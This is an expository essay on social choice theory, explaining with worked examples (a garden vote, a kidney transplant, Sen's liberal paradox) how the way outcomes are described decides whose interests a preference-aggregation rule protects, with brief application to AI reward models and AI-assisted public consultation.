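# How the description of outcomes decides which interests a preference-aggregation rule protects

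## Outcomes, descriptions and aggregation rules

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn many people's preferences or judgments into one collective decision. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes in what each person wants and returns a single ranking or choice. Before a rule can be applied, someone has to decide what the preferences are about. The standard framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, takes the people and the alternatives as given and then looks for a rule. Yet even if the people, their preferences and the rule stay the same, describing the possible outcomes differently may change who loses their property or remove a harm from the record. AI developers now train systems on the preferences of many people, and such a system may supply the description as well as apply the rule.

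### The garden vote

Suppose a village must decide whether Ann keeps her garden and whether Ben keeps his. Three voters give their judgments, and the majority decides each question separately.

| | Does Ann keep hers? | Does Ben keep his? | Do the two get the same treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

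If voters decide separately on Ann's garden and Ben's garden, each keeps their garden by two votes to one. Suppose the same voters decide instead whether Ann keeps her garden and whether she and Ben are treated the same. A majority votes yes on the first question and no on the second, so Ann keeps her garden and Ben loses his. No voter has changed their mind, and each question is still decided by majority vote. If the two questions were about Ben's garden and equal treatment, Ann would lose her garden instead.

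The answers in the bottom row of the table are inconsistent, because two people who both keep their gardens are treated the same. Any two of the answers determine the third, so whoever chooses the two questions also determines the result.

The fictional garden vote takes its pattern from Cariani, Pauly and Snyder's *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (2008). The paper's example is based on the German parliament's 1991 debate over moving from Bonn to Berlin. An imaginary three-member committee votes on whether parliament should move and whether the government should move, and both motions pass. If the second motion is instead that the two should be in the same city (the real parliament considered such a motion), the same committee sends parliament to Berlin and keeps the government in Bonn. The two ballots are equivalent only if each institution must end up in Bonn or Berlin, rather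 than, say, Dresden. The garden vote similarly assumes that each garden is either kept or taken as a whole. If the village could take half of Ben's garden, "different treatment" would no longer mean that he loses all of it.

Cariani and colleagues see no reason why every decision problem should have a primary formulation, and they seem to be right about Bonn and Berlin. One could still argue that one of the ballots about the gardens is the right one, because Ben's garden is a thing in the world and sameness of treatment is a comparison that someone draws afterwards. This argument has more force here because people can own gardens but not comparisons. But it then depends on ownership, which majority voting takes no account of. Anyone who wants Ben's title to count has to put it into the description or into the rule.

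### Worlds, outcomes and representations

A *world* is a way things could turn out with every detail settled, whether or not any model records it. An *outcome* is what a model treats as one possible result, and it may cover many worlds. In the garden vote, "both keep their gardens" is one outcome, which covers worlds in which Ben's roses flourish and worlds in which they die. A *representation* is the way a model describes outcomes: which worlds it tells apart, which features it splits them into, and which options it lists. The *ontology* is the set of objects and properties from which someone builds the representation. Here it contains two people, two gardens and the relation of keeping, but no tenants, so no representation built from it can describe a tenant being evicted.

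A representation contains a function *d* that assigns an outcome *d*(*w*) to every world *w*. If *d*(*w*) = *d*(*v*), the differences between the worlds *w* and *v* cannot affect any later step, because the preferences, the rule and the collective ranking all apply to outcomes.

The literature allows many kinds of things to count as outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists possible worlds, policy platforms, election candidates and allocations of goods as examples of "social alternatives", and contrasts the coarse options of an election with the richly specified states of society that a planner might rank. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, preferred rich specifications. His "social state" is ideally a complete description of the goods each person has, the labor each person supplies, the resources invested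 in each type of production, and collective activities, including putting up statues of famous men. These are still an economist's categories. A description in these terms would show that Ben no longer has a garden, but it has no obvious place to record whether he sold it or a thief took it.

### Three ways to change a description

*Merging* means treating different worlds as one outcome, and *splitting* is the reverse. Suppose the village votes only on how many gardens to keep. Voter 1 answers "two", voters 2 and 3 answer "one", and "one" wins. Voters 2 and 3 disagree completely about whose garden should go, but they can't express this under the merged description, so something other than the vote will decide who loses a garden.

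*Recoding* means describing the same outcomes by different features without losing information. This happened to Ben. Each pair of questions has four possible combinations of answers, which match the four possible results for the two gardens one to one. Cariani and colleagues use this one-to-one match as the formal test. If two complete descriptions in the old language correspond to a single description in the new one, the change has erased a distinction, so it is a merger rather than a recoding. They call a rule translation invariant if recoding never changes its result, and majority voting on separate questions is not translation invariant.

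*Adding or duplicating options* lengthens the list from which people choose. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Although nobody cares much about the floor, the restaurant's supporters divide evenly, 26% for each, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under a rule that counts only first choices. The example also involves some splitting, since the new list distinguishes upstairs from downstairs, but listing the same option twice under two names could have the same effect.

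### The rules

A *preference profile* lists each person's ranking of the outcomes. If Ann ranks *x* above *y* and Ben ranks *y* above *x*, the profile is those two rankings. Some rules need only the rankings, while others need numbers, usually called utilities, that measure how good each outcome is for each person.

A *weighted sum of utilities* multiplies each person's utility by a weight, adds up the results, and selects the outcome with the largest total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two tie if everyone has equal weight. If the people who gain from the second response get double weight, the second response wins.

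*Maximin* ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. In the same example, it ranks the first response higher, because the worst-off person gets 2 under that response and 1 under the other.

Maximin and the weighted sum both compare one person's welfare with another's. Maximin compares levels of welfare, and the weighted sum compares the sizes of gains and losses. Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless, so his framework accepts only rankings.

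*Majority rule* ranks *x* above *y* if more people prefer *x* to *y* than prefer *y* to *x*. Its rankings can form a cycle. If three voters rank three options *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*, majorities prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*.

The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option below it in a person's ranking, then ranks the options by their total points. Suppose five villagers choose between leaving Ben his garden and paving it for a car park, and three of them side with Ben. The garden scores 3 and the car park 2. Suppose instead that the car park is listed twice, as gravel and as asphalt, and everyone slightly prefers gravel. Ben's three supporters give his garden 6 points and gravel 3. The other two give gravel 4 points and the garden none. Gravel wins by 7 to 6, although a majority still prefers the garden to either kind of car park.

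The choice of rule matters too. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters for which three well-known voting methods each rank a different option first. Since the eighteenth century, theorists have studied how the result depends on the rule, but they have given much less attention to how it depends on the description of outcomes. As late as 2008, Cariani and colleagues remarked that few people had asked whether the formal wording of judgments matters.

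All four rules satisfy the *Pareto principle* (provided that the weighted sum uses positive weights), which requires the collective ranking to place one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. This is the least controversial condition in the field, and it also depends on how outcomes are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer a duel to no duel because each overrates his chance of winning. Their preference is unanimous if "duel" is a single option. If that option is split into "the first man wins" and "the second man wins", presumably neither outcome has both men's support.

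### Grades of protection

An interest is *registered* if it makes a difference between at least two outcomes in the representation. Suppose that Carla rents a corner of Ben's garden for her vegetables, and the outcomes in the garden vote do not mention her. If Ben keeps his garden and then evicts her, she is harmed, but the recorded outcome is still "Ben keeps his garden", with no violation. A better rule would not help, because her eviction moves the world from *w* to *v* and both worlds have the same description, *d*(*w*) = *d*(*v*). Any weight on her utility therefore multiplies a difference of zero. She may still get some protection by luck. If she would probably keep her patch as long as Ben keeps his garden, his interest partly covers hers, but only until they fall out.

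A model can record harm to an interest only if the interest is *violable*, meaning that some described outcome sets it back. Registering the interest is not enough. Suppose the model lists only two outcomes, one in which Ben's garden stays as it is and one in which it gets a well. The representation registers Ben's interest because the two outcomes differ in how well they serve it. But neither leaves him worse off than he is now, so the model cannot represent the destruction of his garden. Whether an interest is violable also depends on the baseline, which here is Ben's present situation. A different baseline, such as what Ben has a right to, can give a different answer for the same list.

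A *weighed* interest is a registered interest that can change the collective ranking, though other interests can outweigh it. A registered interest may not be weighed. If the rule simply copies Ann's ranking, Ben's wishes count for nothing, however fully the outcomes describe his garden. A rule can also ignore facts that the description contains. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a transfer takes money from rich Peter and gives it to poor Paul. In a second case, the money still goes from Peter to Paul, but Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases. A rule that uses only the pattern of preferences must therefore judge the two transfers alike, even though the first feeds a hungry man and the second buys a rich man another luxury car.

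One natural remedy is to give more weight to people with more to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, total utility is highest if each vote's weight is proportional to the voter's stake, meaning how much more utility the voter gets from the preferred option than from the other. This would seem to favor Ben over a neighbor who merely likes the view. But a stake is a difference between outcomes as they are described, so if the options on the ballot specify only how many gardens to keep, Ben's stake in his own garden is left out.

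The strongest grade is decisiveness. A person is *decisive* over a pair of outcomes if the collective ranking of that pair must follow that person's preference, whatever everyone else wants. Amartya Sen argues in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that if you prefer pink walls to white and everything else in society is the same, society should let you have pink, even if a majority prefers white. The pairs that differ only in a person's own affairs make up that person's *private sphere*. A ranking alone cannot show which pairs these are. Arrow observed that a man's dislike of factory smoke on his grounds is formally no different from his distaste for heathenism in Central Africa, and concluded that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment. That judgment has to be made through the choice of features used in the description. A person cannot be decisive over a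 pair that a merger has removed, as in the vote on the number of gardens.

### Who writes the ballot

The same problem arises in human votes. Committee chairs have long known the value of choosing the question, and Cariani and colleagues point out that a rule sensitive to framing invites strategic disputes over the framing before anyone votes. In an ordinary vote, though, people can read the ballot and contest how it is framed. Ben can see that the question about his garden is missing and object before the count.

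An AI that combines preferences may build the description of outcomes itself, and the people affected may never see it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting rule, with the affected people as voters and the system's possible outputs as candidates. Someone still has to define the candidates, which Conitzer and colleagues find hard to do for a chatbot. They could be all possible settings of the network's parameters, but no human could rank those. They could also be a few sampled responses, every possible response, or probability distributions over responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) starts from the parameter settings and re-describes them in an "impact space", where maximizing total welfare becomes a linear optimization problem. That is a sensible engineering reason to prefer a description,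 but it has no evident connection with whose interests the description registers.

Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of responses, then use their answers to train a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a single score meant to reflect people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the mathematical objective in this training to a "hidden ballot box", because it applies an unannounced voting rule. The list of candidates is just as hard to inspect, because possible responses are practically unlimited in number. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of near-identical versions of an answer in the sample depends as much on sampling and filtering as on human preference. The reward model also scores each response using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the response and whose features no voter chose.

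Public consultation raises the same problem more plainly. *Agora* (2026) reviews work on language models that cluster and summarize large numbers of public comments, and on AI support for setting the agendas of citizens' assemblies. It reports worries about bias, misrepresentation and too few people having too much power over how comments are interpreted. Suppose a system sorts ten thousand comments on the village plan into a dozen themes, and the council votes on the themes. The organizers could publish the list and let residents dispute it, which would restore much of what a printed ballot offers. If they do not, and the system has put Carla's comment about her vegetables under "support for gardens", the council will count her as another vote for Ben.

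## When different outcomes are treated as the same

Carla, the tenant whose vegetables the village vote left out, lost her protection because different outcomes were treated as the same. No change to the voting rule could have restored it.

### Why no rule can undo a merger

If the description *d* assigns two worlds *w* and *v* the same outcome *o*, a rule defined on outcomes ranks neither world above the other. Such a rule ranks *w* above *v* only if it ranks *d*(*w*) above *d*(*v*), but both are *o*, and no outcome can rank above itself.

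This argument applies to any rule, including majority rule, the Borda count, maximin, every weighted sum, and even a rule that copies Carla's ranking and ignores everyone else's. It also holds however much she cares, because the rule receives a single number for her at *o* even if her utility is 100 in *w* and −100 in *v*.

Someone has to choose that single number, which could be her utility in the most typical world that *o* covers, her utility in the worst one, or an average over all of them. The Bolker–Jeffrey version of decision theory takes the average. As Hild, Jeffrey and Risse explain in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the "desirability" of an event is the mean utility of the states it contains, each weighted by its probability given that the event happens. The choice matters because *o* is still compared with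 all the other outcomes. A merger can therefore do harm both by hiding the difference between *w* and *v* and by changing how they compare with everything else.

### A kidney, given or taken

Suppose Ben needs a kidney and Ann has one that would suit him. There are three worlds, with invented utilities:

| World | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transplant | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ann donates willingly | 6 | 9 | 15 |
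| A surgeon takes the kidney from her | −4 | 9 | 5 |

Ann is a little better off if she donates an organ to Ben, because she has helped him, and much worse off if someone takes it without her consent. A sum with equal weights ranks the willing donation first and the taking last. If Ann refuses to donate, a planner who follows the sum leaves her alone, because that outcome totals 7 and taking the organ totals 5.

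A hospital whose records show only whether an operation took place might merge the two transplants into one outcome, "transplant". If *p* is the probability that Ann consented, given that there is a transplant, her average utility from "transplant" is 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4. Ben's is 9 either way, so the sum is 10*p* + 5, which is more than 7 when *p* is above 0.2. If a quarter of transplants have willing donors, "transplant" wins by 7.5 to 7.

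When *p* is above 0.9, Ann's average of 10*p* − 4 is more than the 5 she gets without a transplant, so she prefers "transplant", as Ben already did. Because they are unanimous, the Pareto principle requires "transplant" to rank first. Suppose *p* is 0.95 because nineteen out of twenty past donors were willing, but Ann has just refused. The surgeon can now carry out only the forced version, yet the model still ranks "transplant" first and counts Ann's own preference in favor of it.

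A competent planner could notice the refusal and set *p* to zero. The sum for "transplant" would then fall to 5, and Ann would keep her kidney. But this works only if the planner records the refusal and knows that it affects how good the operation would be for her, which amounts to splitting the outcome again. If all the records are merged, the planner has only an average and no reason to change it.

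Assuming the worst case doesn't solve the problem either. If the planner assumes that "transplant" gives Ann −4, the sum is 5, and the planner never recommends a transplant. Nobody robs Ann, but Ben gets no transplant even on the days when she wants to donate. Maximin with averages compares Ann's 10*p* − 4 with the 2 that Ben gets without a transplant, so it recommends "transplant" only when *p* is above 0.6. That is safer for Ann than summing averages, but above the threshold she is just as exposed.

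Splitting the outcome again makes it possible to protect Ann but does not guarantee it. If her value after the taking is 0 instead of −4, perhaps because she recovers faster than expected, taking the kidney has a sum of 9 and beats no transplant. The description still includes an outcome that violates Ann's interest, and the rule counts her loss, but that loss of 5 is smaller than Ben's gain of 7. The sum protects her only if the taking would leave her below −2. Maximin still protects her at 0, because she would be worse off than Ben is now, but if she ended up at 3, maximin would also favor the taking. To rule out the taking at every such number, Ann would have to be decisive between keeping her kidney and losing it by force, which requires a description that includes both outcomes.

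### Agreement for different reasons

Ann and Ben had the same estimate of *p* when they agreed on "transplant", but people who agree about a merged outcome often have different ideas of what it contains. The standard example is two men who both want a duel, to which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) assign utilities in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each man gets 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel, and −5 if he loses, which is fatal. A man prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 83%, and each puts his own chance at 85% or more, though they can't both be right. The two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins and to 0 without a duel, so a simple sum would reject the duel whatever anyone believed about the result. But because both men prefer "duel" to "no duel", the Pareto principle applied to those two outcomes requires society to prefer the duel.

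The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in a 1997 paper. The idea had already spread by the time the paper was published as *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and customs to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their traditions alone, since they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. An international organization would pay for the bridge if everyone agreed, and everyone does. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it.

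Mongin argues that an observer who ranks one option above another needs a reason, and that a bare preference is not one. If the observer is supposed to add nothing of their own, the reason has to come from the people. But the people's reasons conflict, and unanimity provides no way to choose between them. This leaves the observer without a verdict, though it doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea. Mongin also assumes that everyone involved is rational, so his argument doesn't depend on people having silly reasons for their preferences.

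Such cases are also easy to construct. Suppose one person thinks rain is likely and prefers tea to coffee, while another thinks rain is unlikely and prefers coffee. Both will like a plan that serves tea if it rains and coffee if it doesn't. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, examples can be constructed whenever two people assign different probabilities and have opposite preferences over some pair of consequences.

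#### Counting only the agreement that rests on shared beliefs

Combining people's beliefs as well as their tastes creates a more drastic problem. If society must have consistent beliefs and utilities and follow every unanimous preference, then under fairly mild conditions either it must copy one person's beliefs or tastes, or no such social preference can exist. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that even a small disagreement can cause this problem. In his model, people may consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. The planner must give at least one person a weight of zero unless there is a distribution that everyone finds most plausible. If Ann's best estimate of some chance is 91% and Ben's is 92%, one of them must get a weight of zero, even though the unanimity requirement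 was meant to respect everyone's preferences.

Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by narrowing the Pareto principle. They call an option a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to lotteries: if everyone is indifferent between two of them, society must be indifferent too. The duel is not a lottery in this sense, so the condition does not apply to it. The condition is still strong. Suppose everyone thinks that some event has a probability of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between getting *x* if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't, and getting *y* if it happens and *x* if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent as well, so if it prefers *x* to *y*, it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when society's probabilities are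 a weighted combination of the individuals' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted combination of theirs. The weights can be negative unless further conditions rule this out.

This deals with the duel, but it doesn't help Ann. She and Ben both put *p* at 0.95, so "transplant" is a lottery. The weights on beliefs add up to one, so society's estimate is also 0.95, and society prefers "transplant" if the weights on the two utilities are positive. Because Ann and Ben share the same belief, their agreement isn't spurious in Mongin's sense, even though that belief happens to be wrong on the day Ann refuses.

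Mongin has a related worry about shared beliefs. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even, but any weighted average of their answers is 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this a direct objection to the restricted condition, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they know. It adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool the information.

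Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test, under which unanimity counts only if some single belief, which nobody need actually hold, would make the preference reasonable for everyone. The duel fails because the first man's chance of winning would have to be above five in six for him to be reasonable, and below one in six for the second man to be. "Transplant" passes because any *p* above 0.9 would make the preference reasonable for everyone. These tests were designed to catch bets between people who disagree. Ann has a different problem, and a description that distinguishes the two transplants would help her.

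#### Splitting can change the answer more than once

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse found a difficulty with trying to fix the problem by splitting outcomes until the hidden disagreements are visible. Suppose Alice and Bob must either both have dessert or both go without, and going without is worth 0 to each of them. The menu lists only "dessert". The group averages their beliefs and adds up their utilities, a simple case of the rule that Gilboa and colleagues' theorem allows.

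| How the menu describes dessert | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Worth to the group on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Ice cream / pie | −16 / 16 | 16 / −32 | −8 |
| Chocolate ice cream / vanilla ice cream / pie | 68 / −100 / 16 | −136 / 320 / −32 | 12 |

Alice thinks pie is three times as likely as ice cream, and Bob thinks the reverse. Dessert is therefore worth 8 to her and 4 to him on average, however finely anyone describes it. But the group's value for dessert depends on the description. In the second row, the group's average belief gives ice cream and pie equal chances. Ice cream is worth 0 to the group and pie is worth −16, so dessert as a whole is worth −8 and the group should skip it. When the ice cream splits into chocolate and vanilla, the group wants dessert again. With suitable numbers for each further split, the group's choice can flip any number of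 times while everyone's preferences stay the same.

A flip like this can happen only if Alice and Bob hold different beliefs. If they agreed on the probabilities, the group's number would always be the sum of theirs, and splitting an outcome would not change it. The numbers are also rather extreme for a dessert (vanilla is worth 320 to Bob), and the theorem does not show how often real groups would meet the problem. But it does mean that a somewhat finer description does not always bring the group closer to the answer a complete one would give. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse note that the flipping would stop if the group's descriptions settled every detail, which is beyond human powers. Mongin repeats a similar complaint against economists who would apply the Pareto principle only after uncertainty has been resolved. The consequences they treat as final are themselves bundles of further uncertain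 consequences.

Some cases would remain even under complete certainty. In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and also make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second, since poor people who are better off may demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want the second and regret the first. Both groups favor the bridge on balance. The outcome here is a single world, but the two groups care about different features of it, and a ranking of whole worlds doesn't show which features produced it.

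### Describing people only by how well off they are

Some mergers are oversights, like the one in the hospital's records, but others are made on principle. The most sweeping of these is *welfarism*, which Sen defined in *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979) as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it, and increases with them. In the notation above, welfarism replaces each world *w* with a list of utilities, *d*(*w*) = (*u*₁(*w*), …, *u*ₙ(*w*)), one for each person. Worlds with the same list count as the same outcome. Utilitarianism, which adds up the list, is one welfarist view, and maximin applied to utilities is another.

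This is a richer description than a set of rankings. It could separate the two transfers of money between Peter and Paul, because a hungry man and a rich man would have different utilities. To show what it still leaves out, Sen used an example which Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, takes from another of Sen's papers of 1979. There are two people. In state *x*, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state *y*, the government has taken some of person 2's wealth and given it to person 1. In state *z*, the government has moved no wealth, but it allows person 1, who is a sadist, to torture person 2. In numbers:

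| | *x*: no change | *y*: redistribution | *z*: torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Sum | 140 | 150 | 150 |

The redistribution (*y*) and the torture (*z*) have the same welfare profile, (70, 80), so by the merging argument no welfarist rule can rank one above the other. Anyone who thinks *y* is better than *x* because of the utilities must think the same of *z*. Total utility is 10 higher in both than in *x*, and the lowest utility rises from 40 to 70, so the sum rule and maximin both rank them above *x*. Sen concludes that the source of a person's utility has to matter, and that the pleasure of torturing someone should not count the same as the pleasure of eating.

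A welfarist can answer that the numbers are unrealistic. Torture victims suffer far more, often for years, than people who lose some wealth. With realistic numbers, *z* would have a different profile from *y* and would rank lower. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued this way about a similar case, in which Nazis want not to have Jews around. He granted that a strong enough desire would have to be satisfied, but said that no actual Nazi's desire was that strong. Chang replies that the desires don't have to be strong if enough people have them. If each victim loses 1,000 and each persecutor gains 1, then 1,001 persecutors outweigh one victim. Hare's answer works better for rules that give special weight to the worst off than for the sum he was defending. Under any of these rules, though, the victim's protection depends on how much the victim suffers.

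The same is true of Ann. The welfare profile is (6, 9) if she donates willingly and (−4, 9) if the organ is taken from her, so the two outcomes differ under welfarism. But if the hospital afterwards pays her enough to bring her up to 6, the profiles are identical, and welfarism treats the two outcomes as the same even though in one of them someone cut her open against her will. A welfarist might insist that a person's utility includes her wish not to have her organs taken, so that no payment could make up for it. That description would protect Ann, but only because someone decided that "utility" should cover this wish.

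### Does the Pareto principle force welfarism?

The best-known formal argument for using a welfare description, despite all it leaves out, is by the law and economics scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They begin with a function *F* that gives a number to every complete description of the world, including any torture in it. They show that if *F* depends on anything besides people's utilities, and is continuous in at least one good, it will sometimes rank one world above another even though everyone prefers the second.

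Sen's example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose *F* is not welfarist and gives the redistribution *y* a score of 10 and the torture *z* a score of 4, even though each person is equally well off in both. Let *z*⁺ be *z* with one extra crumb of bread for each person. Because *F* is continuous in bread, a small enough crumb raises the score only slightly, say to 4.1. Both people are better off in *z*⁺ than in *z*, and therefore better off than in *y*, so both prefer *z*⁺ to *y*. But *F* ranks *y* higher, which violates the Pareto principle. The same argument applies whenever *F* gives different scores to two worlds in which each person has the same utility. The Pareto principle and continuity together therefore require *F* to treat such worlds as the same, however richly they are described.

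Kaplow and Shavell use this to criticize fairness. They argue that anyone who values fairness for its own sake must sometimes favor a rule that makes everyone worse off, including the people fairness was supposed to protect.

Chang answers that a theory of fairness can contain several principles and give the Pareto principle priority over the others. Fairness would then settle only the cases in which people's preferences conflict or give no guidance, so the theory would never make everyone worse off. In his follow-up, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he says that Kaplow and Shavell's result covers only non-welfarist theories that satisfy continuity and independence. Independence means, roughly, that the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on information about other outcomes.

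Sen's example also shows that this answer can produce a cycle, like the majority cycles among three options. Redistribution ranks above no change, on grounds of fairness. No change ranks above *z*⁺, also on grounds of fairness, because person 2 objects to being tortured. But *z*⁺ ranks above redistribution, because both people prefer it. Chang's own proposals rank all the options without cycles by giving up other conditions. He considers those conditions too strict because they would also rule out plausible theories in which people can give up their rights by agreement.

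Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) asked whether Kaplow and Shavell's theorem was fully general without assuming independence and transitivity, which rules out cycles. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that this was beside the point, because their critics had conceded that a society using a non-welfarist principle may come into conflict with the Pareto principle. The two sides seem to be answering different questions. Kaplow and Shavell are right that many familiar ideas of fairness can conflict with the Pareto principle, though not all of them have to, as Chang rightly points out.

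Continuity is also open to dispute. A theory that ranks *y* above *z*, but ranks *z*⁺ above *y* because of a crumb, is very sensitive to small errors in measuring welfare. Woo (2018) finds the original continuity assumption problematic, but recovers the theorem using a weaker condition that is meant to prevent small errors from being magnified in this way. This makes Chang's way out look less attractive, because a planner who can't measure welfare to within a crumb would be unwise to make the acceptability of torture depend on one.

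The Pareto principle may be the weaker premise. Person 1 likes *z*⁺ because torturing someone pleases him as much as the money would. Person 2 likes it because he minds the torture no more than he would mind losing the money. They share no reason except the crumb, and Mongin's objection to the cynics and sentimentalists applies to them too. If an agreement like this gives society no reason to act, violating it is no great fault in a theory of fairness. This defense doesn't cover cases where people agree for the same reason. Suppose a fair procedure would take a crumb of bread from each villager, and they would all rather keep the bread because none of them cares about the procedure. Their unanimity is genuine, and anyone who insists on the procedure has to explain whose interests it serves.

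### Lives and moments

Even a welfarist has to treat more outcomes as the same, because each utility must be assigned to something, usually a whole life. The political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off group, did not measure welfare directly. Instead, as the introduction to *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* explains, he assessed a person's situation by the rights, opportunities, income and other basic social goods that the person could expect over a lifetime. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), considered applying principles of distribution to people's states at particular times instead.

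The choice makes no difference to a simple sum, which comes out the same whether one adds up moments or lives. It does affect maximin. Suppose Ann and Ben each live for two periods:

| | First period | Second period | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A planner can add 1 to either person's first period. If the unit is a life, Ben is the worst off, and only helping him raises the lowest total, from 8 to 9. If the unit is a moment, Ann's first period is the worst, and only helping her raises the lowest welfare in any period, from 1 to 2. The choice of unit therefore determines who gets the help, even though the people, their welfare and the rule are the same in both cases.

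Each unit has something in its favor. People often put up with a bad time for the sake of a better one. If Ann's first period is spent on exams that lead to the second, it would be strange to rescue her at Ben's expense. Parfit's case for moments rests on his view that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves, such as memory and intention, are a matter of degree and may be weak. The weaker they are, the less Ann's good second period makes up for her bad first one, because it looks more like a benefit to somebody else. Parfit's argument seems strongest for great pain, since a good year decades later does nothing to relieve it at the time.

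Each unit also treats some outcomes as the same that the other treats as different. Ann's lifetime total is 10 whether her two periods are 1 and 9 or 5 and 5, so a planner who uses only totals cannot give priority to improving the period at 1. A plain list of moments includes that period but not whose it is. Suppose there are two periods at 1 and two at 9. Ann and Ben might have one of each, giving lifetime totals of 10 and 10, or Ann might have both periods at 1, giving totals of 2 and 18. The list of moments is the same in both cases, so a planner who applies maximin to it has no reason to spare Ann the second bad period.

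## Personal features and the right to decide them

Letting Ann decide what happens to her kidney would protect it. But Sen proved in 1970 that if a rule lets even two people each decide how one pair of outcomes is ranked, it cannot also satisfy the Pareto principle and avoid cycles for every possible set of preferences.

### Sen's theorem

Sen's best-known example is about two men, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would rather see Prude have to read it than read it himself, and his last choice is for nobody to read it.

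| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

What a man reads seems to be his own business. Prude should therefore be decisive between "Prude reads" and "nobody reads", which differ only in what Prude does, and Lewd should be decisive between "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads". The collective ranking follows in three steps:

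1. Prude would rather leave the book alone, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

This is a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, another one ranks above it.

The general proof needs only one troublesome set of preferences for each way the two pairs can overlap. Suppose Ann is decisive over *x* and *y*, Ben is decisive over *z* and *w*, and everyone else shares any preference that Ann and Ben have in common.

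- If the two pairs are the same, Ann can prefer *x* to *y* while Ben prefers *y* to *x*, and no ranking can follow both.
- If the pairs share one outcome, so that *w* is the same as *x*, let Ann rank the outcomes *x*, *y*, *z* and let Ben rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. Ann's power puts *x* above *y*, unanimity puts *y* above *z*, and Ben's power puts *z* above *x*. The book example has this form.
- If the pairs have nothing in common, let Ann rank the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and let Ben rank them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Ann's power puts *x* above *y*, and Ben's puts *z* above *w*. Everyone prefers *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so *x* ranks above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w*, and *w* above *x*.

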